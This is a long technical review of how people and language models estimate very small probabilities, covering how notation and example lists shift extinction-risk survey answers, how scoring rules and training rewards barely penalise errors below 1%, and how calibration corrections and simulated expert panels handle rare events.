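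The two medians fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. Yet the ratio between the medians hardly changed, with the AI figure at 40% of the total in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may therefore have had a steadier sense of how the risks compared than of how large either was.

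### Notation or examples

The second survey changed the notation and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show which change lowered the answers. The table gives the median total extinction risk that each explanation would predict if it alone accounted for the drop.

| Version of the question | Only notation matters | Only examples matter |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, no examples | 5% | 5% |
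| "1 in N", no examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 20 |
| Percentage, rare examples | 5% | 0.0000067% |
| "1 in N", rare examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 15 million |

The institute's two surveys correspond to the first and last rows, where the explanations predict the same result. Only the middle rows could distinguish between the explanations. The respondents were also answering for the second time, which may have led some of them to reconsider.

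Readers debated the result in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One argued that the notation alone could have a large effect, because people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events like elections. Another expected the examples to matter more, and proposed giving some people percentages with examples of rare events and others "1 in N" with examples of common events, such as a die landing on five. That would nearly fill in the middle rows, but not exactly, because examples of common events might pull answers upwards in a way that having no examples would not.

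### Whether examples inform or anchor

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. Examples could teach them what such numbers mean, but could also act as anchors, which are numbers that pull an estimate towards themselves even when they are irrelevant.

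When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number, which is some evidence of anchoring. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer means "no more likely than anything on your list", and a different list would produce a different number. The fall to 1 in 30 million is therefore not evidence that the lower figure is more accurate, and extinction has no reference rate to check either figure against.

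Karger also tried an example on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, using a risk with a known rate. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of a person in the United States dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000, so the ratio error improved from below 0.05 to about 0.7. Anchoring alone would not explain this, because the new guess was well above the lightning figure. But this was a single guess, and Karger did not know whether examples help on average. In an early trial with a few hundred people, some ways of asking had produced more accurate low-probability estimates than others, though Karger did not say which.

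Forecasters could also give comparisons instead of numbers. In a post written with the institute, Avital Morris suggests naming a reference event and asking only whether a risk is higher or lower. Someone who says a risk is less likely than death by lightning but more likely than a random newborn becoming US president has put it between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 300,000. The institute also planned to check whether forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities contradict each other, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the answers.

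### The case for "1 in N"

Someone who thinks an event is possible but very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest percentage above zero in everyday use. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier US survey about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was about 15%. Some people who answered 1% may have meant a far smaller probability.

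The form "1 in N" makes smaller values easier to write. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 takes two more zeros, whereas "0.001%" may look like a typing error. If N is a whole number, the form has no values between 50% and 100% but about 9,000 between 0.1% and 0.01%. It also cannot express zero, so people using it cannot round a small probability down to zero.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies, such as "5 in every 100 people", may be more useful than percentages for presenting risks below 1% to the public, because percentages that small need decimals. But it advises against comparing "1 in N" figures with different denominators, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 since 700 is the larger number. A shared denominator avoids this, since 14 in 10,000 is plainly less than 20 in 10,000. This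 advice is about how people read probabilities, and a notation that confuses readers could still help forecasters produce better estimates.

By the time of the 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated its second survey with experts or superforecasters, whose median estimates of extinction from AI in the tournament were 3% and 0.38% respectively. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, expected the new format to affect these groups less than the public, because many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates drastically. If the superforecasters' estimate fell by three powers of ten, half as many as the public's did, it would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

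### What changes when a model answers

Language models could also be sensitive to notation, partly because each format fixes the order of magnitude at a different point. It depends on the leading zeros in a decimal, the number of digits after "1 in" in "1 in 10,000", and the exponent in "1e-4". In words, replacing "thousand" with "million" changes the estimate a thousandfold. Training text may also favor different values in each format, since "one in a million" is a stock phrase, unlike "0.0001%". Yuchi and colleagues found that models often failed to compare numbers in different notations, which is another reason to expect inconsistent answers.

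No published experiment appears to have compared models' estimates for the same rare events in percentages, decimals, scientific notation and "1 in N". Nobody seems to have given models the institute's survey with and without a list of rare events, either.

Many prompts contain a number that could anchor the model's estimate. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the standard prompt for estimating a patient's risk shows a sample answer of 0.50 for "No" and 0.50 for "Yes". The forecasting prompt in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) gives 0.85 as its example confidence. Either number might pull estimates upwards, and the two decimal places might discourage a model from writing 0.0001, but neither study isolates the effect of its example.

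Karkar and Chopra's format is also a problem for rare events because its confidence number is ambiguous. The model answers "Yes" or "No" and then gives a number between 0 and 1, which could mean its confidence in that answer or the probability of "Yes". Models seem to have used both meanings. Asked whether a stock index would pass a certain level, one model answered "No" with 0.34, which makes sense only as the probability of "Yes". Asked whether tariffs would exceed 150%, another answered "No" with 0.85, which the researchers describe as high confidence. Their scoring formula, however, treats the number as the probability of "Yes".

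That ambiguity may explain why GPT-4.1 had a Brier score of 0.40 on geopolitical questions, far worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, even though it chose the right answer to 88% of them. For the backup pump that fails once in 10,000 starts, a model could correctly answer "No" with a confidence of 0.9999, and the formula would treat this as a 99.99% chance of failure.

Other researchers have varied how many estimates a model gives. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models judge everyday statements by giving either one percentage or five percentages with a weight for each. Only the instructions for the single percentage mention that decimals are allowed, and this alone could make small estimates differ between the two formats. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), asking for several estimates does not always remove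 bias. Averaging them could also raise small values, because one high estimate can dominate an arithmetic mean.

### Events, non-events and parts

A coherent forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested seven models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, for this kind of coherence. They used up to 400 claims, each with a negated, a narrower and a broader version. GPT-4o generated the original claims, which were meant to have probabilities between 10% and 90%.

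The probabilities a model gives for a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. On average across the models, the sum was off by more than 15 percentage points in 64% of cases, compared with 46% for GPT-4o and about 90% for Llama 3. The prompt may have contributed, because it encouraged models to be cautious and give moderate probabilities when unsure. For example, a model could follow that advice by answering 60% to both versions, which would add up to 120%.

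Below one percent, a test in percentage points would miss large contradictions. Suppose a model gives a pump a 1% chance of failing and, in another conversation, a 99.9% chance of starting. The total is 100.9%, which is well within the strictest limit that Freedman and Toni used, 5 points. But the second answer implies a 0.1% chance of failure, a tenth of the first. A better measure adds the log-odds of the two answers:

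D = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(q/(1 − q))

where p is the stated probability of the event and q is that of the non-event. D is zero if they agree. Here it is −4.6 + 6.9 = 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold disagreement. Even this measure cannot detect an error that both answers share. A model that says 1% and 99% for the pump that fails once in 10,000 starts is perfectly coherent and 100 times too high.

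Freedman and Toni also checked whether models gave narrower claims lower probabilities and broader claims higher ones. The models did so for 58% of the narrower claims and 72% of the broader ones. Equal probabilities counted as failures, so some errors may have come from models rounding two different probabilities to the same number. Results from token probabilities support this explanation. Averaging the five most probable numbers, weighted by their token probabilities, raised the success rate on narrower claims from 63% to 71% for GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 76% for GPT-4o. It hardly changed how often the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to a total more than 10 points away from 100%. A floor at 1% would create many more ties, because every narrower version of a 1% event would also get 1%.

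Splitting an event into parts could raise or lower a model's estimate. If a model gives 0.1% to a pump failure and also to each of four separate causes that together cover every failure, the causes add up to 0.4%. Splitting an event into steps that must all happen can lower the estimate. A model that never writes less than 1% can still reach one in a million by giving 1% to each of three steps, provided that each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three figures is twice as high as it should be, the product is eight times too high. Freedman and Toni's narrower claims are the closest published test, but they do not cover all the parts of an event, and none was designed to be rare.

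*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gives models a probability and varies how it is described, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. It examines the models' advice, not their estimates. Its probabilities range from 20% to 80%, so it doesn't test pairs such as a 99.99% chance that a pump starts and a 0.01% chance that it doesn't.

### Reasoning and the agreement among 241 models

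Step-by-step reasoning made little difference in Freedman and Toni's tests. The share of negations that missed by more than 15 points went from 64% to 65%, and the success rate on narrower claims stayed at 58%. The only evidence below one percent is the mammogram case, in which the reasoning model o1-preview gave estimates similar to GPT-4's. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

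A much larger survey also found that the amount of reasoning had little effect on the estimate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models answered with a number between 0 and 1, using as many decimal places as they needed. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. Turning reasoning off multiplied the odds by about 1.05 compared with medium reasoning, and maximum reasoning multiplied them by about 1.07, but both differences could be due to chance. Maximum reasoning also raised the upper end of the models' 90% intervals by 2.7 percentage points.

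The prompt allowed very small answers, so the answer scale did not force the models up to 10%. Their agreement does not mean that 10% is correct. Kauk took the wording from a survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The explanations in 18% of the models' answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written.

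Kauk used a single English prompt, so the results show how closely models agree on one wording, not how they would respond to another. The top of the models' middle range was 4.5 times the bottom. In the institute's surveys, switching to a "1 in N" format with a list of rare events changed the public's median by a factor of more than 450,000. If the new format had a similar effect on models, the estimates from all 241 could shift by a similar factor and still agree closely. The models' 10% also can't be compared directly with the public's 2%, because Kauk's question included disempowerment and had no deadline.

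### A controlled test

A controlled test needs events with known rates. Researchers could choose 100 from death registers, accident statistics and large medical databases, with 20 near each of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Every version of a question should specify the same population and period, and use the same tone, since anxious wording can change chatbots' numbers. Models would answer in four formats:

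- a percentage with any number of decimal places
- a decimal between 0 and 1
- scientific notation
- "1 in N"

The researchers would combine each of these with four sets of examples: none, common events only, a list extending to 1 in 100,000, and a list extending to 1 in 10 million. Each example should use the same notation as the answer, so that lightning appears as 0.0003% in one version and 1 in 300,000 in another. None of the examples should be among the 100 test events. This gives 16 versions of each question. A model would answer each version ten times, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 16,000 estimates.

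For each version, the researchers could fit the line

log₁₀(estimate) = a + b × log₁₀(reference rate).

Perfect estimates have an a of 0 and a b of 1. If a list of rare examples lowers every estimate tenfold, a falls by 1 and b stays the same, which would suggest anchoring. This shift might improve the estimates of very rare events, but it would turn a correct estimate of 10% into 1%. If the examples help the model tell small probabilities apart, b should move closer to 1. A model that writes 10% for a true 10% but 1% for a true 0.01% has a b of one third between those points. Comparing the two rare lists would show whether estimates follow the lowest number in the prompt, as some of the institute's respondents did.

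Answers of 0% need a separate count because they have no logarithm and "1 in N" can't express them. The ten answers to one question are not independent tests, so the analysis should take their median before comparing events. If the ratio errors of 20 events have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, their average is precise to within a factor of about 1.3, which is enough to detect a tenfold shift in any of the five groups. The rates are already known, so the test doesn't require waiting for tens of thousands of outcomes.

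In a second round, researchers could use the same events to compare answers with and without reasoning, ask how likely each event is not to happen, and split each event into alternatives or required steps. Giving the original 16 versions to separate groups of people would cover the versions missing from the institute's experiment and show how much of the public's shift came from the notation and how much from the examples.

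## Scoring, training and correcting small estimates

The scores that researchers normally use to grade forecasts and to train models to forecast better barely penalize a hundredfold error in a small probability, such as an estimate of 1% when the true probability is 0.01%.

### What a hundredfold error costs

If a model gives a probability of q to an event whose true probability is p, its average Brier score (squared error) is

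p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so (q − p)² is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Its average penalty for a wrong forecast is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| True probability | Forecast | Brier penalty | Log penalty (nats) |
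|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0000008 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01% | 0% | 0.00000001 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes writing 1% for a true 0.01% a hundredth as much as writing 50% for a true 60%, and it gives almost no penalty for writing 0% instead of 0.01%. The log score penalizes the same overestimate about half as much as the 60% error. It penalizes the reverse mistake, writing 0.01% for a true 1%, nearly twice as much as the 60% error. The loss that Wu and Hilton used for rare-output rates depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the truth, unlike either of these scores. But that loss requires a known rate, so it can't score a forecast of a one-off event, which can only be compared with what happened.

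Luck can easily hide such small penalties. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each event in a series a 0.01% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. Each time an event fails to happen, the first forecaster's Brier score is better than the second's by 0.0001. If an event happens, the first forecaster's score is worse by 0.0197, which cancels the advantage from almost 200 non-events. Under the log score, one event cancels the advantage from about 460.

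Calibration tests with wide bins can miss the error. Suppose the lowest of ten bins contains 900 forecasts of 1% for events with a true rate of 0.01%, and 100 forecasts of 5% for events with a true rate of 14%. The average forecast and the expected share of events that happen are both about 1.4%, so the bin looks well calibrated, even though 900 of the forecasts are 100 times too high and the other 100 are almost three times too low.

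The choice of question can also hide errors about unlikely outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models about the future of simulated empires in a strategy game. On yes-or-no questions about the most distant dates, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy. When the models instead had to give a range of values for a quantity such as an empire's treasury, scored by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, the correlation was −0.42. The more capable models forecast as if growth would continue, so the top of their range was far too high when it stopped. The top of the range was the value with a 10% chance of being exceeded, so the study did not test probabilities below 1%.

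### How clipping builds in a floor

To keep log scores finite, researchers often set a floor. A common version replaces the probability given to the actual outcome with 0.1% if it was lower. *AlphaBet* proves that, with this floor, writing the true probability of a very rare event earns a lower average score than writing 0%. If an event has a 0.01% chance, a model that writes 0% scores 0 when the event doesn't happen, while a model that writes 0.01% scores −0.0001. When the event does happen, both score ln 0.001, or −6.9. Writing 0% is therefore never worse and usually slightly better. The same is true on average for any event with a true probability below about 0.27%, including those above the 0.1% floor.

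*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for forecasting agents, uses this floor when it computes log loss and when it compares models with market prices. A model that gave an event 0.01% scores the same as a market that gave it 0.1% if the event happens, and better if it doesn't.

Other researchers clip the forecast itself, so that everything below 0.1% counts as 0.1%. This doesn't favor zero, but it removes any reason to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

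A floor can be useful when some recorded outcomes are wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* works out a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fraction η of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round. A forecaster who knows every true probability gets the best log score by raising all forecasts below

2η/(1 + 2η)

to that value, and lowering those near 100% correspondingly. If one outcome in 200 is wrong, this floor is about 1%, and a floor of 0.1% corresponds to one error in 2,000. Such errors also swamp rare events. With one wrong record in 200, events with a true rate of 0.01% would appear to happen 0.51% of the time, and about 50 of every 51 recorded occurrences would be mistakes.

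### Rewards for training forecasters

Reinforcement learning can use these scores as rewards, so their weaknesses also affect training. *AlphaBet* mainly rewards its model with the negative Brier score. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains search agents on live questions, also uses the negative Brier score and gives invalid answers −1, the worst possible score. OpenForecaster-8B combines the Brier score with a reward for accuracy. The Brier score needs no floor on the forecast probability, but it gives a model almost no incentive to separate 0.1% from 0.01%.

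These systems learn by comparing several forecasts for the same question. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.01% scores a millionth of a point higher than one of 0.1%. A forecast of 50% scores 0.11 points higher than one of 60%, a difference about 100,000 times as large. With a log reward, the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% is 0.0009, or zero if forecasts are clipped at 0.1%.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with five different rewards, clipping every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%. All five are proper scoring rules, meaning that without clipping a model gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. They differ in how much they penalize errors in each part of the scale. The penalty for forecasting q when the truth is p can be written as

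∫ (t − p) w(t) dt, with t running from p to q,

where w(t) is the weight that the rule gives to probability t. The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. The log score's weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

One of the five rewards, Beta(2,8), is designed to emphasize low probabilities, but it can be worse than the Brier score for very rare events. Its weight is 72t(1 − t)⁷, which peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero as t approaches zero. If we scale the Brier score to have the same total weight, Beta(2,8) gives less weight than the Brier score to probabilities below about 1.5%, and its penalty for confusing 0.01% with 1% is less than half as large.

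Training with the log reward reduced the calibration error on 965 new questions from 0.110 to 0.043, and training with the Brier reward reduced it to 0.057. The two models' Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.165. Turtel and colleagues measured calibration with ten equal bins, and 28.5% of the events happened, so the results don't show which reward is better below 1%. The training data would also have been too small to teach such probabilities from outcomes alone. Even if all 7,076 training questions had been about events with a 0.01% chance, the expected number of occurrences would have been 0.7.

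A common step in training can push small forecasts towards zero. The standard version of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. *AlphaBet* shows that with large groups, the model then learns to report each outcome's true probability divided by σ + ε, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

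For a rare event, the rewards vary much more when the event happens than when it doesn't. Suppose that half of a model's forecasts are 0.5% and half are 1.5%, and the true probability is 1%. Under the Brier score, the spread of the rewards is about 0.0099 if the event happens and 0.0001 if it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by this spread plus a negligible ε lowers the target, the forecast that training favors, from 1% to about 0.01%. As the forecasts fall, the target falls further. A larger ε weakens the effect.

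*AlphaBet* omits the division. Restoring it in the paper's experiments made the probability scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models on market prices instead of outcomes. A model can learn from a single price of 0.6% that an event is unlikely, whereas the outcome of such an event is almost always "No". The reward was a version of the log score that could not fall below −5. A trained model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When Levy trained on outcomes, the models settled on 50% for every question. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the outcome training used the distorting division, as Levy acknowledged in a note added in 2026.

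A market price doesn't keep a model from being misled by bad information. For a question about whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by a certain date, the market price was 0.6%. A news summary in the prompt wrongly implied that the ceasefire had already been broken, and the model answered 100%.

### Rescaling in log-odds

A cheaper approach is to leave the model alone and correct its answers. One common correction multiplies the log-odds by a slope b and adds a constant a:

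corrected log-odds = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)).

A probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. If a is zero, multiplying by a slope of 1.5 gives −6.9, or a probability of about 0.10%. The table shows how the result depends on the slope.

| Stated probability | Slope 1.3 | Slope 1.5 | Slope 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 0.0006% | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |

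Researchers usually fit the slope to ordinary forecasting questions, most of which have much larger probabilities. At 30%, the three slopes give similar answers, so it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. At 1%, the highest and lowest answers differ sixfold, and at 0.01% they differ fortyfold.

The correction may even move estimates in the wrong direction. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* found that models' stated forecasts were generally overconfident, which calls for a slope below 1. But a slope of 0.7 would raise 1% to 3.9%, making the error worse if the model writes 1% for events with a true rate of 0.01%. Rescaling also can't separate events that received the same estimate, such as a 0.5% risk and a 0.01% risk that the model both put at 1%.

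*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* tested two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Its version of Platt scaling multiplies the probability, rather than its log-odds, by a constant A, adds B, and converts the result from log-odds to a probability. This squeezes small values together. If A is 4 and B is −3, 0.01% becomes 4.7% and 1% becomes 4.9%. Isotonic regression sorts past forecasts from low to high, groups them, and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. It merges neighboring groups where necessary so that the corrected values never decrease. If the lowest group has 200 questions, its corrected value is 0% when none of the events happened and 0.5% when one did.

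### A small model as the corrector

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* proposes the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. A language model with 1 billion parameters takes the question and another model's forecast, and outputs a weighted mixture of five Beta distributions, which are flexible curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The average of the mixture is the corrected forecast. The calibrator learns from the outcomes of past events and the spread of human forecasts for those events. Because its input includes the question, it can correct a 1% forecast differently for different questions.

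The table gives the calibration errors for Qwen3-32B. The researchers fitted all the corrections to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, so the results on Kalshi questions show how well the corrections work on a new platform.

| Method | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
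| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |

On Kalshi, the two standard corrections made the forecasts worse, while the new method still improved them. On the original platforms, the new method also had a better Brier score (0.133) than a version of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained for forecasting (0.137), but the two methods used different training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for comparisons between training and external correction that use the same data, model and computing budget.

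The calibrator is poorly suited to very small probabilities. The human forecasts from Metaculus are histograms with 100 bins. If the bins are equally wide, the lowest covers everything up to 1%, so the calibrator can't learn from them whether people meant 0.5% or 0.01%. To prevent extreme predictions, the researchers required both parameters of each Beta distribution, α and β, to exceed 1. The average of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β), so an average of 0.01% requires a β of more than 9,999. The calibrator could produce such a value, but the study does not report results for forecasts below 1% separately.

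### Models trained to estimate probabilities

Wang and colleagues trained models to give fine-grained probabilities by answering with a token for one of up to 100 equal bins. The width of the bins sets a lower limit on the estimates, and the training targets raise that lower limit further. The researchers replaced each target probability with a bell curve around it and divided the curve among the bins. The narrowest curve they tried had a standard deviation of one percentage point.

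For a target of 0.01%, about 84% of this curve falls in the lowest of 100 bins (counting the part below zero), 14% in the next, and the rest above that. Averaging the bin midpoints with these weights gives 0.69%. The same calculation for a target of 0.1% gives 0.71%. A model that learned its targets perfectly would therefore give almost the same estimate for both, and its estimate for the 0.01% event would be about 70 times too high.

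The training also included pairs of statements in which one was more plausible, and was designed to produce a fixed gap between their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01% are less than one percentage point apart, so aiming for a gap of even one point would push the larger estimate up. Wang and colleagues evaluated their models mainly on ranking statements and choosing the right answer, which would not reveal errors in the size of small estimates.

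### Averaging several runs

Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces random variation. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, averaging ten runs improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143, and averaging three runs improved Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.146 to 0.143. Averaging improved calibration less than the other corrections did, because it can't remove a bias that every run shares. As with digit weighting, the median or geometric mean may be safer than the arithmetic mean.

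### Splitting an event into steps

If models are more reliable at moderate probabilities, another option is to split a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely. For three steps that must all happen,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose a pumping station floods only if the main pump fails during a storm, the backup pump then fails to start, and the staff don't notice in time. If the chances are 2%, 5% and 10%, the probability of a flood is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.01%.

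Errors in the steps multiply, but they can partly cancel. If each of the three estimates is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3, compared with eight when all three are too high.

Wrongly assuming that the steps are independent can cause a much larger error. In the plant's records, the backup pump fails once in 10,000 starts, but most of those starts were routine tests. If one in 20 main-pump failures comes from a power cut that also disables the backup, the chance that the backup fails when the main pump has failed is about 5%. Someone who used 0.01% from the records would calculate 0.02 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in 5 million, which is 500 times too low. A prompt should therefore ask for the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened, and mention anything that could cause several steps to happen together.

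Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this approach for nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their models multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. To calculate the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps that must all succeed, such as gaining access and stealing data.

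The researchers describe several simplifications. An attacker may use the same tactic repeatedly, and a method that has worked once is more likely to work again, so the experts gave one joint probability for all uses of a tactic. Each step either fully succeeds or fails. In some models, the researchers left out evading defenses as a separate step because the other steps' probabilities already included it, and counting it twice would have made the overall chance too low. The researchers advise against using their exact results for decisions.

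### Panels of simulated experts

Murray and colleagues obtained estimates from nine human experts and from language models playing experts. The models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower. The models also expressed less uncertainty.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) developed such panels further. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning, then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz had a model play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They repeated the ransomware part of Murray and colleagues' study and found large differences between models. For the most capable AI in the scenario, the GPT-5.1 panel estimated that 27 groups of attackers would make 310 attempts each,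 while the Claude Opus 4.1 panel estimated that 175 groups would make 900 each. That is about 19 times as many attempts, before accounting for the chance of success.

Most of the simulated experts in the study also mixed up conditional and unconditional estimates. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. Asked for the average ransom, four of the five experts in each panel started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. If the risk model multiplied this by the payment rate again, the result would be less than a third of the correct figure. The discussion made the error worse in the Opus panel, where the only expert who had started from $550,000 cut an estimate of $575,000 to $275,000 after reading the summary. When Lorenz and Fritz asked explicitly for the average among victims who pay, every expert's first estimate for the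 least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

Agreement within a panel is weak evidence of accuracy. Before discussion, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Discussion reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points but left the gap between models at 4.4.

Lorenz and Fritz asked panels to predict how often AI agents would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. Predicted and actual success rates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

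Overestimating the chance of a 0.01% event by five percentage points would make the estimate about 500 times too high. An error of this size matters even when a rare event is split into steps. If three steps each have a 20% chance and the panel estimates 25% for each, the product is 1.6% instead of 0.8%.

These tests provide little information about rates below 1%. Two of the benchmarks have 40 tasks for each success rate, so the lowest rate they can measure above zero is 2.5%. Four of the ten agents found none of the 40 vulnerabilities in one benchmark's detection task, but by the 3/n bound their true success rates could be as high as 7.5%. The third benchmark has 1,507 tasks and could measure rates as low as 0.07%, but the study reports errors in percentage points averaged over all agents. The study's comparisons with human experts also provide little information about probabilities this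 low. In a study of malware development, the average estimates ranged from about 27% to 82%, and a study of melting ice sheets asked for millimeters of sea-level rise rather than probabilities.
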